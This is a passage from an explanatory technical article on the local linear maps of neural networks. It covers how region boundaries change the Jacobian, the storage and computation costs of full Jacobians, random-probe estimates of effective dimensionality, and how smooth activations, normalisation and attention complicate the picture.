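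This happens because, along a ray with no unit switching, each class score is a multiple of the scale *s* plus a constant. A score of 2*s*, for example, overtakes a score of *s* + 3 at *s* = 3, inside a single region. Without additive constants, scaling would neither switch a unit nor change the answer, because of the same scaling property that makes bias-free denoisers robust. The effect that motivated the search for a new unit of explanation therefore depends on the constants.

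Most groups of similar activations in InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 had one recognisable meaning, as did most groups of similar spline codes in GPT-2. However, the directions that a standard factorisation method found in both networks also mostly kept the same meaning across many regions, which weakens the case for replacing directions. Black and colleagues aren't sure the approach's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and they say it doesn't yet split a network into features that people can understand separately.

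### A new region and a new behaviour

We can calculate exactly how much the matrix changes at a boundary. Crossing it changes one entry of one mask, so the two matrices differ by

$$A_{x'}-A_x=\pm\,u\,g^T.$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the number the unit receives, and *u* is the effect of the unit's output on the network's outputs. The change has rank one and size ‖*u*‖‖*g*‖. The network's outputs don't jump, because the unit's value is zero at the boundary.

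In the three-number network from earlier, lowering the last entry of (3, 1, 2) below 1 changes the effective row from (1, −1, 0) to (1, 0, −1). The difference, (0, 1, −1), has the same length as the original row. In a network with millions of units, switching one unit usually changes the matrix much less. If later layers don't pass the unit's value on to the output, *u* is zero and the matrix doesn't change. Hanin and Rolnick therefore distinguish activation regions, which share an activation pattern, from linear regions in the strict sense, which can contain several activation regions. They show that for typical weights there are similar numbers of each, but the matrices of neighboring regions may still differ only slightly.

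We therefore can't tell how far a matrix remains useful by counting boundaries. Suppose a path crosses 10,000 boundaries and each changes the matrix by 0.1% of its size. Unrelated changes would add up to about 10% of the matrix's size, because random changes accumulate as the square root of their number, while changes that all point the same way would add up to ten times its size.

Region density also predicts accuracy poorly. Humayun and colleagues found more regions around test photographs in VGG-16 than in VGG-11, even though both networks reached about 51% accuracy when trained with the same data augmentation.

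To learn how quickly the explanation changes, we would have to measure the matrices along a path between two images. Black and colleagues suggest comparing regions by how much their matrices differ, but they only counted boundaries. The other evidence is indirect. In Ye's small network, matrices for the same digit formed clusters, and the universal patterns of Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that some sensitive directions extend far beyond one region. Both findings would be consistent with a matrix that changes considerably in detail but keeps a few strong directions.

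An analyst could test this directly by blending one photograph into another in 100 steps, computing the same row of the matrix at each step, and plotting its similarity to the row from the first step. This would take only about 100 forward and backward passes per row. Repeating the test with leading singular vectors would show whether they stay similar over more steps than individual rows do.

### A matrix of 91 gigabytes

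A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A network that turns such an image into another of the same size has a matrix with

$$150{,}528^2=22{,}658{,}678{,}784$$

entries. At four bytes each, they take up about 91 gigabytes for one image. Storing the matrices for 1,000 images would take about 91 terabytes, though their average would take no more space than one of them.

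The matrix that Mohan and colleagues decomposed for a patch of 40 by 40 grey pixels takes up only 10 megabytes. The computation needed for a full SVD grows as the cube of the number of rows, so decomposing the full-size matrix would take about 830,000 times as much computation.

Computing the entries for all 150,528 rows would also take about 21 hours at two rows per second, roughly the speed that Navarrete Michelini and colleagues reached with EDSR. Newer hardware should be much faster.

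Classifiers are easier to handle because they have few outputs. With 1,000 classes, the matrix has about 151 million entries and takes 0.6 gigabytes. The Jacobians of hidden layers can still be very large, as they are for the residual blocks that Li and Papyan studied.

The matrices of some denoisers are also mostly zeros. DnCNN has 20 layers of 3×3 filters, so each output pixel depends on a square of at most 41 by 41 input pixels. In a colour version, each row would have at most 5,043 non-zero entries, and the full matrix would shrink from 91 gigabytes to about 3, not counting the space needed to store the entries' positions. A 40-by-40 patch is therefore a reasonable size for studying DnCNN, although near the patch's border the network receives padding instead of the rest of the photograph. A U-Net combines information from a much wider area, so a small patch can leave out connections that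 matter.

### What partial measurements miss

A single row shows exactly how the network computed one output value for this image, but not whether the neighbouring pixel has a similar row. The leading singular vectors, which power iteration can find without storing the matrix, describe the strongest patterns across the whole image. Twenty pairs take up only 24 megabytes, but by themselves they don't show how much of the map they leave out.

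Random probes can supply the missing total. If the entries of *z* are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb E\,\|A_xz\|^2=\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

The analyst sends random images, or probes, through the frozen map and averages the squared size of the outputs. For a projection onto 100 patterns, one probe with Gaussian entries typically gives an error of about 14%, and the average of ten gives about 4%. The sum on the right is the effective dimensionality, which Mohan and colleagues computed from full SVDs of small patches. Probes could estimate it for a full-size photograph.

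Comparing this total with the sum of the leading squared singular values shows how much of it they leave out. If the total is 100 and the 20 largest squared singular values add up to 18, the other patterns account for 82% of it. The probes don't show what those patterns look like. As with single layers, some may matter despite their small gains.

### Smooth units, normalisation and attention

Smooth units such as GELU and Swish have no exact switching points, so networks that use them have no linear regions. Balestriero and Baraniuk extended the spline view to such units by replacing the on-off code with probabilities. Black and colleagues describe the resulting map as an average of the "on" and "off" maps, weighted by these probabilities.

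For Swish, *z* · sigmoid(*z*), the weight of the "on" map at *z* = 2 is 0.88, which gives the frozen line 0.88*z* from the earlier example. The Taylor line, 1.09*z* − 0.42, was more accurate near *z* = 2, but it can be less accurate further away. At *z* = −1, the true output is −0.27, while the frozen line gives −0.88 and the Taylor line gives −1.51.

The programs that enumerate regions don't work directly on smooth units. In a network with sine and cosine functions, Humayun and colleagues replaced each period with five straight pieces before training, and report that this barely affected performance. The same approach might work for GELU, but the regions would then belong to the modified network.

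Normalisation that recomputes its averages for each image causes a different problem. Suppose a network first rescales every image to the same contrast, so that *f*(*ax*) = *f*(*x*) for any positive *a*. Differentiating with respect to *a* at *a* = 1 gives

$$J_x\,x=0 .$$

If we multiply each pixel by its derivative and add up the results, the total is zero for every class, whatever the scores are. The frozen map's contributions plus the net bias do add up to the score.

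In an attention layer, the two matrices can even disagree about the direction of an effect. Take two positions with values $x_1$ and $x_2$ and let the output be

$$a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2,\qquad a=\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1-x_2).$$

At $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0$, the attention weight *a* is 0.88 and the output is 1.762. The frozen row is (0.88, 0.12), so if the weights stayed fixed, raising $x_2$ would raise the output. The derivative is (1.09, −0.09), because raising $x_2$ also moves attention away from the larger value. When $x_2$ rises to 0.1, the real output falls to 1.753, consistent with the derivative.
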